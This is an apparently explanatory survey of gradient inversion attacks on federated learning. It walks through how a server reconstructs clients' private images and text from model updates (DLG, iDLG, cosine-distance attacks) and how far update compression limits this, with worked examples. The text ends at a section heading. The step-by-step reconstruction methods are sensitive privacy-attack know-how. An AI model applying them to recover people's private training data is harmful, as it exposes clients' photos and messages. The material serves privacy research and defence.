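# Gradient inversion attacks in federated learning and how far compressing the updates limits them

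## What clients send in federated learning and what a curious server can do with it

Federated learning trains one machine learning model on data held by many separate parties, called clients, such as phones, hospitals or banks. Each client keeps its data and sends a central server only an update, a list of numbers by which the model should change. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced the term in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They had phone users in mind, whose photographs and typed messages are useful for training and often private. They expected an update to contain much less information than the data behind it, but noted an exception in a footnote. If the model's input is a list of the words in a message, the non-zero entries of the gradient show exactly which words the user typed.

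A gradient inversion attack reconstructs training examples, such as photographs or text, from a client's update and the model the server sent out. Slow uploads already give clients a reason to send smaller updates, which also give an attacker fewer numbers to work with. Researchers disagree about how much protection this provides. Rostami and Kia (2025), in *FedMPDD*, present privacy as a natural by-product of their compression method. Yue, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Gives a False Sense of Security in Federated Learning*, had argued against treating privacy as a by-product of compression.

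### One round of training

A neural network has p adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, which form a vector w. Training lowers the loss, a measure of how wrong the network's outputs are on the training examples. The gradient of the loss has one entry per parameter, which is the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter increases, so a small step against the gradient lowers the loss.

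*Federated Learning* (Konečný, McMahan and colleagues, 2016) describes a round in four steps. First, the server picks some of the clients, and these download the current model wₜ. Second, each of these clients computes an update from its own data. Third, the clients send their updates to the server. Fourth, the server averages the updates and applies the result to produce the next round's model, wₜ₊₁.

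In the simplest scheme, FedSGD, the update is a single gradient. Client k computes gₖ, the average gradient over a batch of its examples, and the server takes one step of size η:

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η Σₖ (Nₖ/N) gₖ

Here Nₖ is the number of examples behind client k's gradient and N is the total over all clients in the round, so clients with more data count for more. FedSGD needs a great many rounds. FedAvg needs fewer, because each client trains for a while before it reports. The client copies wₜ and, for every batch b of B examples, takes the step

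w ← w − η ∇ℓ(w; b)

where ℓ is the loss on that batch. After E passes through its data the client has taken E·Nₖ/B steps. It sends the total change, Δₖ = w − wₜ, and the server computes

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ + Σₖ (Nₖ/N) Δₖ

A client that makes five passes over 500 examples in batches of 50 takes 50 steps. The server receives only the sum of those steps, not the models in between. If the client makes one pass with all its data in a single batch, FedAvg reduces to FedSGD. McMahan and colleagues needed 10 to 100 times fewer communication rounds with FedAvg than with FedSGD.

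### What the server knows

The usual attacker is an honest-but-curious server, which follows the protocol but analyses everything it receives. It has the model's architecture and weights, since it sent them out, and it has each client's update unless the clients use secure aggregation to hide their individual contributions. Yue and colleagues assume it also has public data, pretrained networks and ample computing power. A malicious server alters the model or the protocol so that updates leak more. *Dealing Doubt* (Shi, Kotevska and colleagues, 2024) reports that such attacks can scale to arbitrarily large batches, where honest-but-curious attacks struggle. These alterations leave traces, and *Hear No Evil* (2025) proposes that clients look for them with statistical checks on the weights before training.

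For the honest-but-curious server, the attack is an inverse problem. Going from data to update is easy: anyone who has the model can feed it a guess and compute the gradient which that guess would have produced. The attacker has to go the other way, from the update to the data. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning*, write this as a minimisation. With a compression step C added to their formula, it reads

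minimise over x̂:  D( u, C(g(x̂, ŷ)) ) + λ ω(x̂)

In this expression, u is the update the server received, x̂ is the guessed batch, ŷ is its labels, and g(x̂, ŷ) is the gradient they produce. D measures the mismatch, for example as a squared distance or an angle. The prior ω is a penalty on guesses that do not look like real data, and λ sets its weight. Many attacks work out the labels first and search only for x̂, because searching for both at once is difficult.

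If each example consists of n numbers, a server trying to reconstruct a batch of B examples has B·n unknowns. A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has n = 3,072, so a batch of eight has 24,576 unknowns. ResNet-18, a common image classifier, has about 11 million parameters, and its gradient provides one equation for each, so without compression the server has hundreds of times more equations than unknowns.

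### Why clients compress, and how

Researchers began compressing updates because uploading them is slow. McMahan and colleagues assumed that a client would upload at 1 MB per second or less, and Konečný and colleagues cited average American broadband speeds of 55.0 megabits per second for downloads and 18.9 for uploads. Rostami and Kia put the size of one uncompressed ResNet-18 update at about 42 MB, and a client sends a new update in every round it joins.

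The main methods are easiest to compare on a gradient with only four entries, g = (8, 10, −6, −5).

**Top-k** keeps the k entries of largest magnitude and sets the rest to zero:

topₖ(g)ᵢ = gᵢ if |gᵢ| is among the k largest, otherwise 0

With k = 2 the server receives (8, 10, 0, 0). The share kept is k/p, which is 50% here and 1% when 99% of a gradient is pruned. The client must send positions as well as values, and in a gradient of 11 million entries each position takes about 24 bits, in addition to 32 for the value. The server also learns from the positions that every missing entry was smaller than the ones it received. *Sparsified SGD with Memory* (Stich, Cordonnier and Jaggi, 2018) also defines a random-k variant, which picks the entries at random. The client can then specify the positions with a short random seed, and they carry no information about the data.

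**Quantisation** sends every entry, but with fewer bits. In the scheme of Alistarh, Grubic and colleagues (2016), in *QSGD*, the client sends the length of the gradient, ‖g‖, and rounds each entry at random to one of s evenly spaced levels or to zero:

Q(gᵢ) = ‖g‖ · sign(gᵢ) · ξᵢ

where ξᵢ is one of the two multiples of 1/s on either side of |gᵢ|/‖g‖. The nearer multiple is the likelier one, in such proportions that the average comes out right. The example has length 15. With s = 3 the levels are 5, 10 and 15, so the entry 8 becomes 10 with probability 0.6 and 5 with probability 0.4. The entry −6 becomes −5 with probability 0.8 and −10 with probability 0.2, while 10 and −5 already lie on a level and stay as they are. At one setting of s, this costs about 2.8 bits per entry in place of 32.

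**Sign compression** is the extreme case, with one bit per entry. The plain form sends (+1, +1, −1, −1). Karimireddy, Rebjock and colleagues (2019), in *Error Feedback Fixes SignSGD and other Gradient Compression Schemes*, add one number, the average magnitude:

C(g) = (‖g‖₁/p) · sign(g)

where ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the magnitudes. The server then decodes (7.25, 7.25, −7.25, −7.25).

**Low-rank compression** treats a layer's gradient as a matrix M and sends two thin matrices whose product approximates it. PowerSGD, the method of Vogels, Karimireddy and Jaggi (2019), in *PowerSGD*, starts from the thin matrix Q left over from the previous step and computes

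P = MQ,  P̂ = P with its columns made orthogonal and of length 1,  Q = MᵀP̂,  M ≈ P̂Qᵀ

The example matrix M has rows (8, 10) and (−6, −5). If the old Q is the column (1, 0), then P is the first column of M, (8, −6), and P̂ is (0.8, −0.6). The new Q is (10, 11), and multiplying P̂ by the new Q gives a matrix with rows (8, 8.8) and (−6, −6.6). This saves nothing at this size, but for a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix at rank 2 the client sends 4,000 numbers instead of a million. When Vogels and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, they cut the traffic per epoch (one pass through the data) from 1,023 MB to 8 MB at rank 2. Test accuracy was 94.4%, against 94.3% without compression. PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library, includes the method, but in *From PowerSGD to PowerSGD+*, Xie, Chen and Yuan (2025) constructed a case in which it never converges.

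**Random projection** sends m weighted sums of all the entries, with random weights. In Rostami and Kia's version each uⱼ is a random vector of +1s and −1s. The client sends the m sums sⱼ = uⱼ·g and the seed that generated the vectors, and the server forms

ĝ = (1/m) Σⱼ sⱼ uⱼ

Take u₁ = (1, 1, 1, 1) and u₂ = (1, −1, 1, −1). The client sends 7 and −3, and the server decodes (2, 5, 2, 5). This is a poor copy of g because the estimate is right only on average over many draws. The gradient (1, 3, 1, 2) would also have produced 7 and −3. Rostami and Kia argue that this protects privacy because, when m is far below p, infinitely many gradients fit the same message and the server cannot tell which one the client had.

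The server may still be able to work out the data. Most lists of p numbers are not the gradient of any photograph, so the many gradients that fit a message may include only one that a real image could produce. Projection also preserves more information than the decoded copy suggests. *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (2026), a study of image models, uses projection as an analysis tool, shrinking gradients with millions of entries to 8,192 numbers. This preserves the distances among 20,000 such gradients to within about 10%. An attacker needs only distances like these to find which of several candidate images best fits an update.

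Clients can combine compression methods. Konečný and colleagues applied a random rotation to the update, kept 6.25% of the entries and encoded each in 2 bits. This made the update 256 times smaller for the compressed layers and slowed convergence only slightly.

Clients can also send less by training fewer parameters. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) fine-tunes a pretrained model by freezing a weight matrix W and training a correction BA of low rank r, where the matrices A and B form the adapter. Clients then send updates only for the adapter. For a small vision transformer at rank 128, this reduces the number of gradient entries from roughly 21 million to about 3.5 million, according to *Breaking the Privacy Promise*.

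### Error feedback

Crude compression can move training in the wrong direction. Karimireddy and colleagues give the example of a gradient that is 4 a quarter of the time and −1 otherwise. Its average is +0.25, so the parameter should go down. But the gradient is negative three times out of four, so a method that uses only its sign pushes the parameter up on average.

The remedy is error feedback. The client keeps a memory e of whatever compression left out, and adds it to the next gradient before compressing again:

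send C(g + e), then set e ← g + e − C(g + e)

With top-2 and the earlier gradient, the client sends (8, 10, 0, 0) and stores (0, 0, −6, −5). Suppose the next gradient is (6, 7, −5, −4). The client adds the stored values to get (6, 7, −11, −9), then sends (0, 0, −11, −9) and stores (6, 7, 0, 0). Karimireddy and colleagues prove that training with error feedback converges at the same rate as training without compression. Their intuition is that the client eventually sends all the gradient information.

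Error feedback helps training, but it may also help an attacker. A kept share of 1% describes a single round, and a server that watches the same client for many rounds will receive much of the rest. The rest arrives combined with values from other rounds. The −11 above, for example, is a sum of entries from two rounds, computed on two different models and perhaps on different examples. *Stochastic-Sign SGD for Federated Learning with Theoretical Guarantees* (2020) warns that error feedback on the client's side may increase leakage when clients use a differentially private form of sign compression, but it does not measure the effect. This leakage may not occur in large federations, because a phone that takes part only once never sends its memory. *FetchSGD* (2020) moves the error correction to the server for that reason.

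### Judging a reconstruction

Researchers who test an attack have the original images and can score the reconstructions against them. RMSE, the root mean squared error, is the typical difference between corresponding pixels. PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, puts the same quantity on a logarithmic scale in decibels. For pixel values between 0 and 1,

PSNR = 20 · log₁₀(1/RMSE)

so an RMSE of 0.1 is 20 dB and an RMSE of 0.01 is 40 dB. SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares brightness, contrast and structure, and reaches 1 for identical images. LPIPS passes both images through a pretrained neural network and measures the distance between the features it extracts. Higher is closer for PSNR and SSIM, lower is closer for RMSE and LPIPS.

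None of these scores measures whether a person would recognise what is in the picture. A portrait shifted a few pixels to the left gets a bad RMSE even though the face is still there. *Privacy Assessment on Reconstructed Images* (Sun, Gazagnadou and colleagues, 2023) tested the scores against human judgement, with five annotators for every reconstruction. The study ranked 14 image classifiers by how much each one leaked, once by score and once by how often people recognised the result. Agreement with the human ranking was 0.29 for SSIM and 0.40 for LPIPS, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. In one pair of reconstructions, PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS were all better for the image that nobody could recognise than for the one that people could.

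The scores are also inconsistent with each other, mostly when reconstructions are bad. In *SoK* (2025), a benchmark of data reconstruction attacks, the correlation between SSIM and PSNR was 0.429 over all reconstructions and 0.993 after low-quality ones were excluded. Compression tends to produce such low-quality reconstructions. So although a near-perfect score is good evidence of a leak, a low score is only weak evidence of safety. A claim that a compression method protects clients is more convincing if people, or a classifier used in their place, have also examined the images.

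## 2017 to 2019: from partial leakage to Deep Leakage from Gradients

McMahan and colleagues argued that updates reveal little, citing the data processing inequality, which implies that nothing computed from a dataset can contain more information about it than the dataset itself. The inequality does not imply that an update contains much less, since an update containing a complete copy of a photograph would also satisfy it. McMahan and colleagues also expected dense models such as image classifiers to be harder to attack than models that take word lists, though they conceded that attacks were still possible.

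Google made the same argument for a commercial product. *Applied Federated Learning* (Yang, Andrew and colleagues, 2018) described a model that decides when the Google Keyboard, which had over a billion installs, should show a search suggestion. Phones trained the model on their owners' clicks and sent updates to a server, which deleted each update after adding it to the model. The phones used neither secure aggregation nor differential privacy, which masks each contribution with calibrated noise. Yang and colleagues acknowledged that users therefore had to trust the server with their individual updates.

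In *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, Zhu, Liu and Han (2019) recovered whole images and sentences from gradients, which people had long believed were safe to share. Researchers already knew of several partial leaks by then.

### Words, properties and look-alikes

A language model first looks up each word in a table called the embedding matrix, which has one row of numbers per word. The non-zero rows of this table's gradient reveal which words are in the batch, though not their order, as with the word lists that McMahan and colleagues warned about.

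In *Exploiting Unintended Feature Leakage in Collaborative Learning*, Melis, Song and colleagues (2018) tested whether a known text was in someone's training data by checking whether all its words appeared among the non-zero rows of the embedding gradient. This test never misses a text that was in the batch, but larger batches contain more words and so cause more false alarms. On Yelp reviews of health services, 92% of the matches were correct with batches of 32 reviews and 62% with batches of 512.

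Melis and colleagues also inferred properties of a batch that were unrelated to the model's task. To detect sunglasses, for example, the attacker collects photographs of people with and without them, computes the gradients each group produces on the current model, and trains a classifier to tell the two sets of gradients apart. The attacker then applies this classifier to the victim's update. When the model's task was to recognise gender, the attack detected batches with sunglasses perfectly, although sunglasses and gender were almost uncorrelated in the data. The attacker was another participant, who sees only the sum of everyone else's updates, and on image tasks the attack weakened with more than about a dozen participants. A server that receives each update separately does not have this problem.

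*Deep Models Under the GAN* (Hitaj, Ateniese and Perez-Cruz, 2017) describes an attack that generates images with a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network learns to make images that a second network accepts as real. The attacker, who is one of the participants, uses the shared model as the second network and trains the first to make images that the model assigns to the victim's class. The attacker then gives these images a false label and trains the shared model on them. When the victim's device corrects the error in its next updates, it reveals more about the class. Hitaj and colleagues argued that sending only some of the parameters would not prevent the attack, because it works as long as the model learns to classify accurately.

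A GAN attack produces images that resemble the class, not any particular training example. This is a serious leak if every image in the class shows the same person. But when Melis and colleagues ran the attack on a gender classifier, it produced a generic female face, and nobody could tell from it whether a specific woman's photograph was in the data.

### Recovering the input of a fully connected layer

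One kind of layer does reveal its exact input. Phong, Aono and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy-Preserving Deep Learning via Additively Homomorphic Encryption*, showed this for simple networks, as part of a case for encrypting gradients. In a fully connected layer, every output is a weighted sum of all the inputs plus a constant called the bias:

y = Wx + c

Here x is the input, W the weight matrix and c the vector of biases. Let δᵢ be the output error, the rate at which the loss rises as output yᵢ rises. Increasing the weight Wᵢⱼ by a small amount raises yᵢ by xⱼ times that amount, while increasing the bias cᵢ raises yᵢ by exactly that amount. So the gradients are

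∂ℓ/∂Wᵢⱼ = δᵢ xⱼ  and  ∂ℓ/∂cᵢ = δᵢ

and the server recovers the input by dividing one by the other:

xⱼ = (∂ℓ/∂Wᵢⱼ) / (∂ℓ/∂cᵢ)

Take a layer with three inputs and two outputs, where the input is (0.2, 0.8, 0.5) and the output error is (−0.3, 0.7). The client sends these eight numbers:

| | Weight gradient | Bias gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Output 1 | −0.06, −0.24, −0.15 | −0.3 |
| Output 2 | 0.14, 0.56, 0.35 | 0.7 |

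Dividing the first row of the weight gradient by −0.3 gives (0.2, 0.8, 0.5), and so does dividing the second by 0.7. Either row is enough to recover the input, so half of the message is redundant. The server can do this without the label, the loss or even the weights, as long as at least one output has a nonzero error. If the layer has no biases, each such row still gives the input up to an unknown scale factor.

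Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues (2020) proved in *Inverting Gradients* that this works for any fully connected layer, whatever comes before or after it in the network. If all the earlier layers are fully connected too, the server can work back to the data. Because it knows the weights, it can use the error at a layer's output to calculate the error at that layer's input, which is the previous layer's output. It then recovers the previous layer's input by dividing that layer's weight gradient by this error, and repeats until it reaches the network's input. Only the layer where it starts needs a bias.

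Most image classifiers begin with convolutional layers, which apply the same few weights at every position in the image. The gradient for each weight is a sum over all positions, so a single division cannot separate their contributions. The last layer is usually fully connected, but dividing there recovers only the features that earlier layers extracted from the image.

Batches cause a similar problem. Suppose the client averages the gradient above with that of a second example, whose input is (0.6, 0.4, 0.1) and whose output error is (0.5, 0.1). The first row of the average is (0.12, −0.02, −0.05) with a bias gradient of 0.1, and dividing gives (1.2, −0.2, −0.5). These are not even valid pixel values. In general, the division returns a weighted average of the inputs,

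Σₖ δᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾ x⁽ᵏ⁾ / Σₖ δᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾

where k runs over the examples in the batch, and the weights can be negative.

But averaging does not always hide the data. The second row of the same averaged gradient is (0.10, 0.30, 0.18) and its bias gradient is 0.4. Dividing the row by the bias gradient gives (0.25, 0.75, 0.45), which is close to the first input because the first example contributed seven eighths of the error at that output. If only one example in a batch has a non-zero error at some output, the division recovers that example exactly.

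### Matching the gradient

To attack convolutional networks, researchers replaced the division with a search. Wang, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Beyond Inferring Class Representatives*, started from random noise and adjusted it until it produced nearly the same update as the client's data, using a prior that favours smooth images. They then used the resulting images to train a GAN to imitate one particular client. In one experiment, the victim's photographs showed people with glasses, and the GAN generated those people with glasses even though other clients held pictures of the same people without them.

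Zhu and colleagues published their attack six months later and called it Deep Leakage from Gradients. They used nearly the same search, but treated its output as the final reconstruction. They also recovered the labels, and used neither a GAN nor a prior. The algorithm runs as follows:

1. Take the model, its weights w and the gradient g that the client sent.
2. Fill a dummy input x̂ and a dummy label ŷ with random numbers from a normal distribution.
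3. Compute the dummy gradient ĝ that this input and label produce, as a client would.
4. Compute the squared distance D = ‖ĝ − g‖².
5. Change the dummy data in the direction that reduces D: x̂ ← x̂ − η ∂D/∂x̂ and ŷ ← ŷ − η ∂D/∂ŷ.
6. Repeat from step 3 for a fixed number of iterations, then output x̂ and ŷ.

The attack changes the dummy data and keeps the weights fixed, the reverse of ordinary training. A class label such as "cat" cannot change gradually, so the dummy label is a list of numbers, one per class, which a softmax function turns into probabilities.

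A model that predicts wx + c, with weight w = 1 and bias c = 0, shows how one step works. Its loss is half the squared error. The client has x = 2 and y = 1, so the prediction is 2, the error is 1, and the client sends a gradient of (2, 1) for the weight and the bias. The attacker guesses x̂ = 1 and ŷ = 0, which gives a gradient of (1, 1), so D = 1. The derivatives of D are −4 for the input and 2 for the label. With η = 0.1, the new guess is x̂ = 1.4 and ŷ = −0.2. Its gradient is (2.24, 1.6), and D falls to 0.42. The input guess has moved towards 2, but the label guess has temporarily moved away from 1. Only x̂ = 2 and ŷ = 1 bring D to zero, and further steps of a suitable size lead there.

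Step 5 involves second derivatives, because the attacker differentiates something that is already a gradient:

∂D/∂x̂ = 2 Jᵀ(ĝ − g)

J is a matrix with one row per parameter and one column per input value. Each entry is the rate at which one component of the gradient changes with one input value. For ResNet-18 and a 32 by 32 colour photograph, J would have about 34 billion entries. Machine learning libraries can calculate the product without building J, so each iteration takes only a few times as much computation as an ordinary training step.

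Zhu and colleagues used L-BFGS instead of the plain steps shown above. This optimiser estimates the curvature of D from its recent steps and uses the estimate to choose better ones. It works best when D is smooth, but most image classifiers use ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and so has an abrupt bend. So they replaced it with the sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped curve. They also removed strides, the settings that make a convolution skip positions and shrink the image.

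With a batch of several examples, the plain algorithm converged too slowly. Zhu and colleagues attributed this to the order of the examples. The average gradient is the same in any order, so a batch of eight has 8! = 40,320 equally good solutions, and the search has no reason to prefer any one of them. Their remedy was to update one dummy example at a time, taking the examples in turn. On a 20-layer network, Zhu and colleagues then needed these numbers of iterations to recover CIFAR images:

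| Images in the batch | Iterations |
|---|---|
| 1 | 270 |
| 2 | 602 |
| 4 | 1,173 |
| 8 | 2,711 |

The number of iterations per image thus rose only slightly, from 270 to about 340. The recovered images could come out in a different order and had more stray pixels. The attack did not work on more than eight images at once or at resolutions above 64 by 64 pixels. A reviewer for NeurIPS (2019), the conference that published the work, noticed this limit and asked whether averaging over several batches, as federated learning does, would already prevent reconstruction.

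### Results on images and text

For their main image experiments, Zhu and colleagues used ResNet-56, a 56-layer classifier, with the two changes described above. The images came from four datasets: handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs of objects (CIFAR-100), house numbers (SVHN) and faces (LFW). Digits on a plain background were the easiest to recover, and faces took more iterations. The recovered images looked almost identical to the originals, with a few stray pixels.

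Deep Leakage from Gradients also reports the mean squared error, the square of the RMSE, with pixel values between 0 and 1. Its error was below 0.03 on all four datasets, while a GAN-based method taken from Melis and colleagues had an error above 0.2. A uniform mid-grey image can never have an error above 0.25, so the older method was hardly better than a blank picture when measured pixel by pixel. On house numbers, it produced a recognisable 9, but not the 9 in the training data. An error of 0.03 corresponds to a PSNR of about 15 dB, at which an image can still be visibly wrong, so the published pictures are better evidence of accurate recovery than this number.

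Geiping and colleagues doubted that the attack worked on deep networks. They wrote that Zhu and colleagues had demonstrated it only on a small four-layer network. They ran the same kind of attack, which uses L-BFGS to minimize the squared distance between gradients, on 100 CIFAR-10 images with several restarts per image. On the small network with random weights, the average PSNR was 46 dB, which is close to a perfect copy. On a 20-layer ResNet, also with random weights, it was only 10 dB. The exact reconstructions therefore depended heavily on the network.

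The results also depended on the models having random weights. Zhu and colleagues wrote that the attack could happen at any time during training, but they tested it only on untrained models, and trained ones later proved much harder to attack in this way.

For text, Zhu and colleagues attacked BERT, a language model that learns by filling in masked words. Words cannot change gradually, so the attack searches for embedding vectors, then replaces each vector with the word whose row in the embedding matrix is closest. One test passage, from the NeurIPS conference website, included the sentence "Child care will be available". The dummy text started as unrelated word fragments. After 20 iterations most of the passage was in place, but this sentence still read "child care will be glare". After 30 it was correct. The non-zero rows of the embedding gradient would have revealed which words the passage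 contained, but this attack also recovered their order.

### Noise, low precision and pruning

Zhu and colleagues then tested defences that clients could use against the attack. They counted a defence as successful if the reconstructed image was no longer recognisable by eye, and they measured the accuracy of a CIFAR-100 classifier trained with gradients altered in the same way.

| What the client sends | Test accuracy | Reconstruction by Zhu and colleagues |
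|---|---|---|
| Unchanged gradient | 76.3% | Recognisable |
| Gaussian noise, variance 0.0001 | 75.6% | Recognisable |
| Gaussian noise, variance 0.001 | 73.3% | Recognisable |
| Gaussian noise, variance 0.01 | 45.3% | Not recognisable |
| Gaussian noise, variance 0.1 | 1% or less | Not recognisable |
| 16-bit numbers | 76.1% | Recognisable |
| 8-bit integers | 53.7% | Not recognisable |
| Gradient with more than about 20% pruned | Not reported | Not recognisable |

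Gaussian noise protected the images only when there was enough of it to ruin the model's accuracy. Laplacian noise gave nearly the same accuracies and stopped the attack at the same two levels. Using 16-bit gradients barely reduced accuracy but did not protect the images.

The apparent trade-off with 8-bit integers does not apply to quantisation in general. *Deep Gradient Compression* (Lin, Han and colleagues, 2017) cites figures for TernGrad, which allows only three values per entry and reduced the accuracy of AlexNet, an older image classifier, by just 0.89 percentage points. The loss of more than 22 points with 8-bit integers was therefore probably due to how Zhu and colleagues rounded the numbers, not to a limit on what 8 bits can represent.

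Pruning seemed to be the exception to the trade-off. Zhu and colleagues set the smallest entries of the gradient to zero, as top-k compression does, and varied the share pruned from 1% to 70%. Pruning up to 10% had almost no effect on the attack. At 20% the recovered images had obvious artefacts, and beyond that they were unrecognisable.

Lin and colleagues compressed the gradient of ResNet-50 from 97 MB to 0.35 MB by sending only 0.1% of its entries, with no loss of accuracy. Zhu and colleagues reasoned that compression is a practical defence, because clients can prune more than 99% of the entries without harming the model and the attack fails when they prune about 20%. They concluded less optimistically, in the same paper, that only defences that start to reduce accuracy prevent the leak.

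The inference combines the results of two different procedures. Zhu and colleagues tested privacy by pruning a single gradient and discarding the pruned entries. Lin and colleagues measured accuracy with a form of error feedback, in which clients sent the missing entries later, so everything was eventually sent. Even when clients kept only 0.1% of the entries, most parameters got an update every 600 to 1,000 iterations.

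A bigger weakness is that Zhu and colleagues did not adapt their attack to pruning, so it was still optimised to match every entry of the gradient, including those that the client had set to zero. In the earlier example of a fully connected layer, a client using top-4 compression sends 0.56 and 0.35 from the second row of the weight gradient and both bias gradients, −0.3 and 0.7. The server fills in zeros for the rest. No input could have produced this gradient, since the first row now fits only (0, 0, 0) and the second only (0, 0.8, 0.5). For an attack that minimises the squared distance, the best fit would be (0, 0.68, 0.42), even if it were given the true output errors.

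An adaptive attacker would ignore the zeros, divide 0.56 and 0.35 by 0.7, and recover 0.8 and 0.5 exactly. Top-k also puts a bound on the remaining input. The missing entry for the second output must be smaller than 0.3, the smallest magnitude the client sent, so the input is below 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. The attack therefore failed at 20% partly because it did not account for pruning, and later attacks that did showed that the threshold does not hold.

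Earlier evidence also showed that sending less does not stop every kind of leak. Melis and colleagues had two parties train a model on student essays and reviews while exchanging only part of their gradients, and tried to infer which region the writers came from. The attack's AUC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, was 0.93 with the full gradient and 0.84 with only 10% of it.

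## 2020 to 2021: reconstruction from deep, trained networks

Zhu and colleagues had recovered near-exact images only from smooth networks with random weights. But clients receive a model with random weights only at the start of training. On deep, trained ReLU networks, the attack's optimiser, distance measure and handling of labels all caused problems.

Geiping and colleagues pointed out that L-BFGS estimates curvature that involves third derivatives of the network. The slope of a ReLU jumps from 0 to 1 at the bend, and its higher derivatives are zero everywhere else. A deep network has many of these bends, so curvature estimated from recent steps is a poor guide once the next step crosses one.

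The squared distance causes a different problem, because gradients shrink as a network learns. Geiping and colleagues argued that the length of a gradient mostly shows how well the model already fits the example, while its direction carries information about the content. Suppose the client sends the gradient (0.03, 0.04). One guess produces the gradient (0.3, 0.4), which has the right direction but is ten times as long. Another produces (0.04, −0.03), which has the right length but is at a right angle to the true gradient. The squared distance is 0.2025 for the first guess and 0.005 for the second, so minimizing it favors the guess with the wrong direction.

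The joint search for label and image could also settle on the wrong label, and it then had to distort the image to compensate.

### Reading the label from the last layer

Zhao, Mopuri and Bilen (2020), in *iDLG*, showed that the server can calculate the label directly. Most classifiers turn their outputs into probabilities qᵢ, one per class, and use the cross-entropy loss, −log q_c, where c is the correct class. The output error for class i is then

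δᵢ = qᵢ − 1 if i = c, otherwise δᵢ = qᵢ

Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so δᵢ is negative for the correct class and positive for every other class. A training step would therefore raise only the correct class's output.

If the last layer has biases, the server reads the error δᵢ for each class i from the bias gradients. If not, it can use the weight gradient. Row i of this gradient is δᵢ·a, where a is the vector of features entering the layer. These features are never negative after a ReLU or a sigmoid, so only the correct class has negative entries in its row.

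For example, suppose the model gives three classes the probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the second class is correct. The output errors are 0.7, −0.8 and 0.1. With features (2, 0, 1), the rows of the weight gradient are (1.4, 0, 0.7), (−1.6, 0, −0.8) and (0.2, 0, 0.1). Only the second row has negative entries, which identifies the correct class. If features can be negative, the server instead looks for the row that points in the opposite direction to all the others, which works with three or more classes.

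The rule holds for any architecture with this loss and at any stage of training. Zhao and colleagues compared it with the joint search on LeNet, a small convolutional network, using random weights and 1,000 runs per dataset. The joint search found the correct label for 89.9% of MNIST digits, 83.3% of CIFAR-100 images and 79.1% of LFW faces, while the sign rule was always correct. The rule also made the image search faster. On one face, the attack needed 90 iterations instead of 200 to reach the same quality.

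Zhao and colleagues could recover the label only from the gradient of a single example. In a batch, the positive errors of other images can cancel the negative ones. In *See through Gradients*, Yin, Mallya and colleagues (2021) reduced this problem by using the smallest entry in each class's row of the gradient instead of the row's sum. For example, in a batch of two images, only the first might belong to a given class. If their output errors for that class are −0.4 and 0.3, and their features are (1, 0) and (0, 3), the averaged row is (−0.2, 0.45). Its sum is positive, which would hide the label, but its smallest entry is still negative. For a batch of B images, the server ranks the classes by their smallest entry and takes the B lowest as the labels.

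Yin and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. In batches of 96 images, it recovered 98.1% of the labels, compared with 82.1% using sums. The method assumes that no two images in a batch share a label, and the test batches met that condition.

### Matching the direction of the gradient

Geiping and colleagues took the label as known and changed the rest of the attack. They solved

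minimise over x̂ in [0, 1]ⁿ:  1 − (ĝ·g) / (‖ĝ‖ ‖g‖) + λ TV(x̂)

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the dummy gradient ĝ and the client's gradient g. The first two terms are the cosine distance, which is 0 when the gradients point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles, regardless of their lengths. In the example with two guesses, this distance is smaller for the first guess, which is the better one.

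TV is the total variation, the sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels. A row of pixels with values 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 has a total variation of 0.3, while 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.4 gives 0.6. This prior favours smooth areas over speckle.

Geiping and colleagues replaced L-BFGS with Adam, an optimiser that sets each step from running averages of past slopes and does not estimate the full curvature. They gave Adam only the sign of each pixel's slope, a technique from research on adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to fool a classifier.

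"Inverting Gradients" reports an ablation of its method in attacks on a trained ResNet-18. The full method averaged 20.12 dB PSNR over ten CIFAR-10 images. Replacing Adam with L-BFGS reduced this to 5.13 dB, and replacing the cosine distance with the squared distance reduced it to 15.13 dB. Removing total variation lowered the average by only 0.16 dB, less than the statistical error, and using signed gradients also helped only slightly. The improvement therefore came mainly from the optimiser and the distance measure, and hardly at all from the total variation prior.

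Geiping and colleagues then ran the new attack on the 100 CIFAR-10 images on which they had tested the old one, with a single run per image instead of 8 or 16 restarts. The table shows the average PSNR in decibels:

| Attack | LeNet, untrained | LeNet, trained | ResNet, untrained | ResNet, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared distance with L-BFGS | 46.25 | 13.24 | 10.29 | 6.90 |
| Cosine distance with Adam | 18.00 | 18.08 | 19.83 | 13.95 |

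The old attack failed completely on the trained ResNet, since even a plain mid-grey picture always scores at least 6.0 dB. The new attack scored 13.95 dB, which corresponds to a typical pixel error of 0.20. That error is still large, but the images were recognisable, and Geiping and colleagues thought they looked better than those from the untrained ResNet, which scored almost 6 dB higher. The new attack did far worse than the old one on the untrained LeNet. The old attack uses L-BFGS, which can reach a nearly exact solution when the network is smooth, so it would still be the better choice against such networks.

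Geiping and colleagues also attacked single ImageNet photographs, which have about 50 times as many pixels as CIFAR images, through a trained ResNet-152. To avoid choosing favourable cases, they took every thousandth image of the validation set. Two pictures of tench, a kind of fish, came out clearly, but one of a black swan revealed almost nothing. The reconstructions of a snake and a gecko each showed the animal twice, and few objects kept their original position. The researchers attributed this to data augmentation, the random alteration of images during training. Additional layers gave little protection, although the old attack's results had suggested otherwise.

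Finally, they tried to recover 100 CIFAR-100 images from one averaged gradient. Most of the results were unrecognisable, but in the five best the object was easy to identify. Averaging therefore protects some images in a batch much less than others. Which images can be recognised depends partly on the random starting point, so an attacker can try again from a different one.

### Batch-normalisation statistics as a prior

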